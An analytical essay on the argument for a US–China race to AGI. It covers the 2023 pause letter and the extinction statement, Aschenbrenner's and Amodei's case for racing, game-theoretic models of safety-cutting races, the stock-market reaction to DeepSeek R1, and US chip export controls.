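In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts should agree on safety rules, the letter said, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to stop. More than 31,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. The letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", but this was a race between companies, and the letter did not mention China.

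About two weeks later, Eric Schmidt brought China into the argument by opposing a pause "because it will simply benefit China", according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023). In the same interview he accepted much of the letter's diagnosis, saying that the warnings about AI might be understated and that companies could end up in "a race to the bottom". He preferred to let the industry write its own guidelines, since few people in government understood the technology.

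The organisers had already replied to this objection in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that six months was too short for anyone to catch up and that nobody would win by building an AI people could not control. The first point holds up fairly well. A year later, even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to race, thought the best Chinese models had only recently matched GPT-4. But the organisers also admitted that the rules they wanted would take longer than six months to set up, and Schmidt's objection is much stronger against a pause of several years.

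The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked the warnings themselves in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. The website of his firm, a16z, summarises the essay as saying that AI won't kill everyone but that failing to pursue "global AI dominance" is a considerable threat. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that he divided the alarmists into "Baptists", who sincerely believed in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who took advantage of the panic.

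A month later Andreessen described how mentioning China changed his conversations in Washington. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*, quotes his account of two conversations with the same official. In the first, the official wanted to punish technology companies, but in the second, after Andreessen mentioned China, the official said that "we need to beat the Chinese". Andreessen gave a serious reason for the change, which was that Beijing uses AI to control its population and sells the same tools to other governments. But he also invests in AI companies, so he stood to gain from the official's new position, and he had accused the Bootleggers of the same kind of self-interest.

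### Were the warnings advertising?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction by AI should rank among the world's priorities, along with other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading laboratories, among the signatories. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities, but no leader of Meta did.

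Critics asked why executives would warn that their own product might kill everyone. In March, the columnist Brian Merchant had suggested that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Altman's position, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeated his argument. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a bid for influence. Facebook had once asked for regulation and then helped to shape it. O'Shaughnessy gives Altman's testimony to Congress as an example of how such a bid could work. Altman said that AI needed licences, though "not for what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, which concerned products he was already selling.

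The people behind the warnings responded to objections. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that governments needed to deal with both present harms, such as misinformation, and the risk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute conceded that it might be wrong about how near AGI was, but thought the consequences too serious to ignore if it was right. It also suspected that the laboratories would welcome a pause and were continuing only because their competitors were.

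The charge of advertising fits some signatories much better than others. Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak freely, and most of the professors had no AI product to sell. The heads of the big laboratories are harder to judge. They didn't sign the March letter, which would have committed them to a six-month pause, but they did sign the May statement, which required nothing of them. This is consistent with marketing, but also with fearing the technology and seeing no point in stopping alone.

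Whatever the motives, the comparison with nuclear war encouraged people to think of AI as a weapon. Hendrycks said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb. But many of those scientists helped build the bomb because they feared Germany would build it first.

### The argument for getting there first

Three texts published in 2024 argued for reaching AGI first. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October. In November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made AGI the subject of the first recommendation in its annual report to Congress.

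The argument for reaching AGI first rests on four premises: that AGI is near; that once it exists, AI will take over AI research and improve very quickly; that a short lead at that stage will become a lasting one; and that a lasting lead for an authoritarian state would be a disaster.

Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought America was well ahead but that China could catch up by outbuilding it and stealing its methods. In a decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Its factories could make chips about as fine as those in Nvidia processors from a few years earlier, which he considered good enough. American labs had better algorithms but guarded them so poorly that Chinese spies could steal them. Shortly after publishing, Aschenbrenner started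 an investment fund that mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. According to Transformer, it came to manage more than $1.5 billion.

Amodei devoted most of his essay to the good AI could do. His section on geopolitics proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a RAND Corporation draft. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary chips from its rivals. The coalition would then have "robust military superiority" and would offer other countries a share in the benefits if they stopped opposing democracy. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, opposed the strategy but acknowledged that it was gaining supporters. Tegmark later described people in AI safety as increasingly split, with one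 camp wanting to race to superintelligence "safely".

The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The original Manhattan Project was a secret government programme with its own laboratories, but Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025) that the government would sign contracts with AI companies. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

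### How near, and how fast?

Aschenbrenner reached his date by extending existing trends in computing power, spending and algorithms. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, these trends implied AI that could do any remote job by about 2027 and superintelligence about a year later. O'Shaughnessy had already warned against this kind of reasoning, arguing that trends in machine learning had often stopped, good training text might run out, and chatbots still made up basic facts.

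Lawfare published a reply to Aschenbrenner that questioned his timeline and his comparison of GPT-4 to a bright high school pupil. It also raised the political objection that, if superintelligence is only a few years away, "national security powers can justify nearly anything" to get there first, including nationalising laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers. Two years on, the technical doubts look much weaker, but the political objection does not depend on them, since a widely believed deadline can justify drastic measures even if it turns out to be wrong.

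Some writers who do not want a race also support the second premise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow this, though proponents reply that AI would also help design better chips. Aschenbrenner admitted that nobody knows how much obstacles would slow progress, but thought that a decisive military advantage would not require anything "godlike".

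### From a short lead to a lasting one

The argument depends most on its third premise, which has a gap that proponents sometimes overlook. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains that they expect progress to compound once AI does the research, so the distance between leader and follower could only grow. But suppose that two countries' AI doubles in capability every three months and that one country is six months behind. The leader's AI will always be four times as capable, and the absolute difference will keep growing, but the follower will still reach every level six months after the leader. To make the lead last, the leader has to improve at a faster rate or use those six months to stop the follower.

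Aschenbrenner thought the leader could stop the follower, and his main example was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He argued that if superintelligence produced a century's worth of military advances in a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. In a fast enough intelligence explosion, he thought even a few months might be enough.

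But China, unlike Iraq, has hundreds of nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner suggested that better sensors could find hidden submarines, that tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. These are guesses about technology that does not exist, and a leader would have to be very sure of them before relying on them, because even one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

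In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the jump in military power would have to be very sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one or see it coming and interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. They doubt that AGI would be enough, since a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it first, so they limit their argument to superintelligence. Their doubt is a problem for the commission, which asked for a race to AGI.

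### Who could be trusted with victory?

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would end dictators' dependence on soldiers and police who might disobey. Robots would enforce the ruler's orders, and AI would examine every citizen for signs of dissent, so no coup or uprising could succeed. He pointed to China's mass surveillance and its detention of a million Uyghurs as reasons not to trust the Communist Party with such power. He wanted democracies to win because they can correct their mistakes, though he did not claim to know which values were right.

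Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by today's America would be better than one dominated by China. But they doubt that America would stay a democracy after winning, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence could overpower the rest of the country as easily as they could a foreign army, and they would have built it quickly and in secret. Aschenbrenner saw the temptation to do so, and hoped that Americans would "rely on the wisdom of the Framers". That hope is not a safeguard, although America does have courts and elections to build on, and China's rulers face neither. Amodei shares some of the doubt. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive.

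### The missile gap

In the late 1950s John F. Kennedy and other American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and that America was ahead. Belief in a "missile gap" had already helped to speed up America's missile programme.

Critics of the AGI race fear a repetition. On the day the commission published its report, a freelance journalist wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the call for a race rested on "threadbare evidence". The report described the two countries as "neck and neck", as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* noted, but this referred to important new technologies in general. In 2017 Altman spoke of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", for which intelligence officials found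 no evidence, and this is an even closer parallel.

The precedent is less damaging to Aschenbrenner, who wrote of what would follow "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" and did not say that China was already racing. He could also point out that governments can underestimate a rival too, as the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, years before the CIA thought likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, instead calls his story "performative", meaning that it helps to create the dangerous world it claims to describe. Learning that influential Americans plan to gain complete dominance over China could be enough to wake Beijing up to AGI.

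### What a rival would do about it

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises without testing them and argue that they make racing a bad idea. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China's leaders should be willing to take great risks to stop an American project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. They can steal the results and keep up if the project's security is weak, and they have more reason to attack if it is strong. Aschenbrenner himself expected the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous".

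In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, argued that this danger could be a source of stability. They were an unlikely group, since Hendrycks had organised the extinction statement, Schmidt had opposed the pause, and two months earlier Wang had bought a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". They agreed that a country with the only superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*), so they expected no great power to let another build one. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, first by hacking it and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the cold war doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and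 warned that an American Manhattan Project would invite such attacks.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because an attack is easy to recognise, whereas nobody knows which training run would justify bombing a data centre. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months would also leave little time to decide, and each side would need good information about the other's progress. Aschenbrenner proposes instead that once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal before China became desperate, promising not to interfere in its affairs and giving it a share of the benefits. China would have to trust that promise while losing the means to enforce it.

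The alternative is an agreement not to build superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner thought would collapse. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a few more made little difference. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating.

Katzke and Futerman reply that this treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma when it is really a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence, and the data centres needed for superintelligence are hard to hide.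 Katzke and Futerman admit that hiding them would become easier if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

This result depends on the score of 2 for racing alone, which is so low because the winner might start a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Aschenbrenner would put the score much higher, at least for a country with a two-year lead and time to be careful. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

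Katzke and Futerman think a rational country could still choose to race. Suppose America puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 percent, and the chance that China will build one if America doesn't at 20 percent. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. To prevent that, an agreement would have to lower the chance that China builds one.

### Why rivals cut safety

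Aschenbrenner worried that a close race would leave no time for safety. More than a decade earlier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modeled the same problem mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

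A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is close to how Aschenbrenner describes a Chinese victory.

In an example with µ and enmity both set to 1, two teams compete without knowing their own or each other's capability. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, so the two keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. Neither goes lower, because a team that dropped to 0.4 would win more often but cause so many disasters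 that its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. With both teams at 0.5, the race ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had kept complete safety.

Teams stop cutting safety when the added risk of disaster outweighs the benefit of a better chance of winning. When a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *s* times the enmity *e*. But the team also raises the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The benefit and the risk are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With µ at 2 instead of 1, skill counts for more, and the two teams in the example would take no risks.

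The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each has less chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

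A team that knows it is weak will take risks that it would have no particular reason to take if it didn't know. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close its nearest rival is and is only as cautious as its lead allows. Its safety level is the size of its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3.

This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead makes caution possible. It also suggests reducing the enmity between the teams, a remedy he had little faith in, because halving it improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But the teams in their model cannot agree to stop, the option Katzke and Futerman consider most important.

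The result about information poses a problem for treaties. Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping its promises may also learn how close it is to superintelligence, and in the model that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. But *AI race*, a reference article for effective altruists, points out that secrecy is also a problem, because teams that hide their progress from one another will find it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

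## January 2025: DeepSeek and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street. In *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, Carew, Cooper and Banerjee attributed the fall to worries about a cheap AI model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company affiliated with a hedge fund. American politicians soon treated the model as a warning that the United States could lose the AI race, but the pattern of gains and losses that day suggests that investors were mostly worried about something other than the race.

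### What DeepSeek had achieved

DeepSeek published a report on its V3 model in the last week of December 2024 and released R1 on 20 January 2025. It made R1 by further training V3's base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 reasons at length before answering. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, which makes it cheaper to run. R1 is an open-weight model, and DeepSeek also let users read its reasoning, which was unusual at the time.

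R1 came close to o1 on an index that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests. R1 scored 139.7, and the full o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. Their 90 percent confidence intervals do not quite overlap, so o1's lead was probably real. R1 scored well above V3 (133.1) and the preview version of o1 (135.8), which OpenAI had released in September. Beating the preview after four months was fast, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, by Epoch AI's count.

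Much of the excitement concerned a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure in its V3 report by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers the computing for V3's training but excludes earlier research and trial runs of design variations. Because it assumes rented chips, it also isn't the price of building a data centre. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1 at roughly another $294,000.

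Taboga compares these sums with Stanford estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The Stanford figures are also for computing costs, so the comparison is fairer than one with an American company's whole research budget. But most of the evidence for DeepSeek's efficiency came from DeepSeek itself, and analysts later doubted some of it.

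DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for the preview version of o1. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) report in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days. On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it had trained R1 on their outputs. Nobody had confirmed this when Mercer and colleagues wrote. If it was true, DeepSeek's costs were low partly because OpenAI had already paid for some of the work.

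### One chip, four readings

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" (Brown, *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*). Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Kai-Fu Lee had made the same comparison in 2018, but to describe China's shock at AlphaGo.

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared what four groups wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release: the US government, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Reddit users, and users of the Chinese discussion site Zhihu. They looked for the dominant interpretation in each group's writing and asked how it connected physical things, such as chips and data centres, to a political story. DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia could sell in China under American export controls.

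US officials described Nvidia's chips as a way to limit Chinese AI, but one with gaps. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua said that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that export controls could hold back Chinese AI. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek too, but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users mainly connected the chips with Nvidia's share price.

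Liu and Widder conclude that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the race isn't simply a fact. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because someone who discusses a share price may still believe in the race. Enthusiasts on two websites also can't represent two countries, and we can't infer from the dominant interpretation in a set of texts how many people held it.

Their more important claim is that talk of a race helps to produce the evidence for one. Officials use it to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and people then cite these real measures as proof that a race is under way. Export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials used that success to justify more controls. Xinhua's writers argued that sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate on their own, an argument that also gives China a reason to spend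 more.

Liu and Widder find a similar loop in the belief that better AI requires ever more computing power. Investors who held this belief paid for data centres, which then served as evidence for it. R1 might have weakened the belief, since DeepSeek had apparently needed a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its American rivals used. According to Liu and Widder, neither government gave it up. US officials responded to R1 by arguing for more energy and faster construction.

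The loop exposes a weakness in the case for export controls. If supporters treat a Chinese failure as evidence that the controls work and a Chinese success as evidence that they leak, no result can count against the controls. Supporters could answer with a testable claim, such as that DeepSeek would have built a much better model with unrestricted chips. The loop doesn't prove that the rivalry is only talk, though, since R1's test scores did not depend on what American officials said about China. To show that race talk caused a particular restriction, Liu and Widder would also need evidence of what officials would have done without such talk.

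### How much of the fall was about Nvidia?

Share prices move for many reasons, so economists use event studies to separate the effect of a piece of news from a general market move. They first estimate how a company's shares normally follow the market, using a period before the event. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which covers 29 releases of AI models, uses a period that runs from 250 to 30 trading days before each release. The abnormal return is the company's actual return minus the return that the market's movement would predict:

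abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The term β measures how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, so shares with a β of 2 typically fall 2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. The term α is the shares' average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Adding the abnormal returns for several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 percent. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.46 percent, according to Baystreet.ca's *Nvidia's Market Cap Drops By A Record $589 Billion*. In the simplest version of the method, α is 0 and β is 1, so Nvidia's abnormal return was −17.0 − (−1.46), or about −15.5 percent. That accounts for roughly $540 billion of the $593 billion loss. But Nvidia's shares tend to swing more than the market. With an illustrative β of 2, the predicted fall would be 2.9 percent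 and the abnormal return −14.1 percent.

The S&P 500 is an imperfect measure of the market here because Nvidia itself made up 6.8 percent of it. *Nvidia Almost Single-Handedly Takes Down the S&P 500* attributes 1.2 points of the index's 1.5-point fall to Nvidia, which means the other companies lost about 0.3 percent. Measured against them, Nvidia's abnormal return was −16.7 percent. The Milwaukee Independent reported that most American shares rose that day. On any of these assumptions, the general market explains less than 3 points of Nvidia's 17-point fall.

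An event study doesn't remove the effect of other news about the same company or industry. Many companies were reporting earnings at the time, and Trump had taken office on the day of R1's release and announced the Stargate plan the day after. But the other losses on 27 January also suggest that DeepSeek was the cause. The chipmakers Broadcom and Marvell fell 17.4 and 19.1 percent, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. The financial news service MNI reported that Vistra, a power company that investors associated with data centres, fell 28 percent. Chip, power and infrastructure companies exposed to AI lost a combined total of more than $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025).

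*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper, studied the trading days from 21 to 28 January. Large AI companies and makers of computers and electronics had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6 percent. Zhao also identified companies that might use AI rather than build it, based on whether their managers had talked about generative AI in calls with investors. These companies gained 1.2 percent relative to others, or about $200 billion in total. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a smaller event study, also found a significant negative reaction in American semiconductor shares.

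### Why the fall took a week

Four trading days passed between R1's release and the crash in Nvidia's shares, and the $5.576 million figure had been public since December. If share prices absorbed all public information immediately, the shares would have fallen on 21 January, the first trading day after the release.

Public attention seems to explain part of the delay. American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped when R1 came out, kept climbing, and peaked on 28 January, according to Zhao. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the crash followed when markets opened the next day. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to 27 January. But that date is based partly on Nvidia's fall, so it isn't independent evidence that attention caused the fall.

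Investors also got new information that week. Taboga notes that outside analyses of R1 and the first figures on its use circulated before prices moved. A little-known company's claims had become more credible, and the app's popularity showed that Americans would use a Chinese model. The delay therefore suggests that both attention and new information moved prices, but the dates don't show how much each contributed.

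Zhao found that the gains among companies likely to use AI continued over the following month. If attention alone had moved prices, they should have drifted back as people lost interest. Managers at these companies also became more likely than others to discuss adopting DeepSeek or similar models. This is fairly good evidence that hype wasn't the whole explanation for the gains, though Zhao accepts that returns alone could not rule it out. It isn't evidence about Nvidia, which Zhao counted as a supplier.

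The delay also makes the results sensitive to the choice of dates. Researchers who choose 27 January because Nvidia crashed that day are bound to find a large reaction. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* lists R1's release and its "market recognition" a week later as separate events, and the later date may have this problem. Zhao's window is safer because it begins on the first trading day after the release.

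### Did investors react to a race?

The event studies give good evidence that news about DeepSeek moved share prices, but the price changes offer little support for the claim that investors were reacting to a race between nations. Investors who thought China was about to win a race to AGI would probably have sold shares in the American companies trying to build it. Alphabet fell 4.2 percent and Microsoft 2.1 percent, but Meta rose 1.9 percent and Amazon rose slightly. The heaviest losses were at companies that sell chips and electricity, which would earn less if AI needed less hardware.

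Taboga interprets the crash as a reaction to news about what AI costs to make. DeepSeek's nationality may have added to the surprise, because American export controls were supposed to hold Chinese companies back. But an equally cheap model from California might have lowered Nvidia's share price almost as much.

A second Chinese release provides a useful comparison. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of tests. Unlike R1, it wasn't especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of output, half of OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running the whole set of tests cost only 29 percent less. Taboga compares the two market reactions:

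| Shares or index | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba (China) | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (China) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (China) | no data | −35.1% |

Among the companies compared, those whose shares fell most in July 2026 were Chinese companies that sold models similar to K3. Their losses are easier to explain if investors saw the release as new competition in a crowded market than if they saw it as a victory for China. Shares in Alibaba, which also builds AI models but has many other businesses, hardly moved.

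The falls at Alphabet and Meta are more consistent with worries about Chinese competition. Alphabet fell more than it had in January 2025, when Meta's shares rose. But Taboga doesn't adjust the figures for general market movements. Investors were already revaluing chip companies that week, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Nvidia fell only about 3 percentage points more than the S&P 500, and less than the semiconductor index.

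### Nvidia's recovery and the sell-off of autumn 2026

By the time of K3, Nvidia had long since recovered from the DeepSeek crash. In October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion, up from about $3.5 trillion just before the crash. Its quarterly revenue almost doubled in a year, from $44 billion to $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, according to Taboga. On the day of the crash, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* had correctly doubted that the companies building AI would pause their plans.

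Cheaper AI seems to have increased demand for chips, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use a resource more efficiently but find so many new uses for it that total consumption rises. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, handled about 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out and 58 trillion in July 2026. The closed models of four leading American laboratories handled nearly forty times as many tokens as before, even though their share fell from 64 to 23 percent. Part of this growth came from reasoning models and AI agents, which use more tokens for each task.

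The recovery doesn't show that investors were foolish to sell in January 2025. If demand had grown more slowly, cheaper models could have left Nvidia with fewer orders, as those investors feared.

AI shares fell sharply again in autumn 2026, but China had less to do with it. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). On the day of the DeepSeek crash, the index had fallen 3.07 percent. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), described worries about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off. Investors also wondered whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

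### Investors with a stake in the story

Talk of an AI race could still affect share prices indirectly, by persuading governments and companies to spend more on AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund holds energy, chip and data-centre shares that stand to gain if Americans accept his argument that their country must build faster.

Shares in chip and power companies fell the most on 27 January, which shows that news of Chinese progress can cost their investors money. Americans have a reason to build more data centres if China is building enormous ones, but they may decide that they have already built too many if a Chinese company succeeds with much less hardware. Investors in chips and power therefore had good reason to welcome the officials' argument that efficient Chinese models made faster construction more important.

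Companies that use AI have almost the opposite interest, since they benefit from cheap models whichever country produces them. Some gained just by associating themselves with DeepSeek. MNI reported that shares in Aurora Mobile, a small technology company, rose 142 percent after it announced that it would integrate DeepSeek's model.

We can't tell from an investor's stake whether the investor is sincere. Aschenbrenner published his argument before he started the fund, and someone who believed it would buy these shares. The studies of DeepSeek also don't establish that his essays, or race talk in general, have raised any prices. Researchers could test this with an event study of speeches and policy announcements instead of model releases, if they could find enough that fell on days without other important AI news.

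## 2022 to 2026: the race argument in American law, chip policy and lobbying

Between 2022 and 2026, American officials cited the race with China both when they cut off China's supply of advanced chips and when they let Nvidia sell China some of those chips. Companies used the same argument to oppose safety laws and to support tax credits, faster permits and looser copyright rules. It persuaded presidents and their advisers more often than it persuaded the Senate and the California legislature, which also weighed other concerns.

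An official who mentions China when announcing a policy may have chosen the policy for other reasons. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Transformer reports that David Sacks then said R1 showed "President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO". But the Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer, so R1 can't have been the cause.

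Better evidence would be a record of what officials told each other before they decided, or a decision that changed soon after someone brought up China while little else changed. Cases where people made the argument and lost also matter, because almost any argument looks influential if we count only its successes.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department cited concerns about weapons, military planning and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, whereas the old policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan gave this speech before the controls were imposed, and the goal he set explains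 their severity, so the speech is good evidence that a race of some kind was among the reasons for them.

Whether AGI was the goal of the race is less clear. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a change in 2021 and 2022, when people who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to focus on the risk that China would reach AGI first and gain some unspecified advantage. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the controls to a few people from CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission. These careers show that the people involved knew the argument about AGI, but not that it decided the policy. Transformer also says that officials became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so this concern probably does more to explain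 why the administration kept tightening the rules than why it introduced them.

Chinese developers felt the effects of the chip controls. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (IT Brief New Zealand). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also says the controls made AI development in China more costly and uncertain. It says Chinese companies adapted by using chips that complied with the rules, building models that needed less computing power, and improving their software. Phenomenal World (2025) thinks it no less probable that the controls encouraged innovation in China than that they held it back. The controls may have both slowed Chinese laboratories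 and led them to work more economically.

### California's SB 1047

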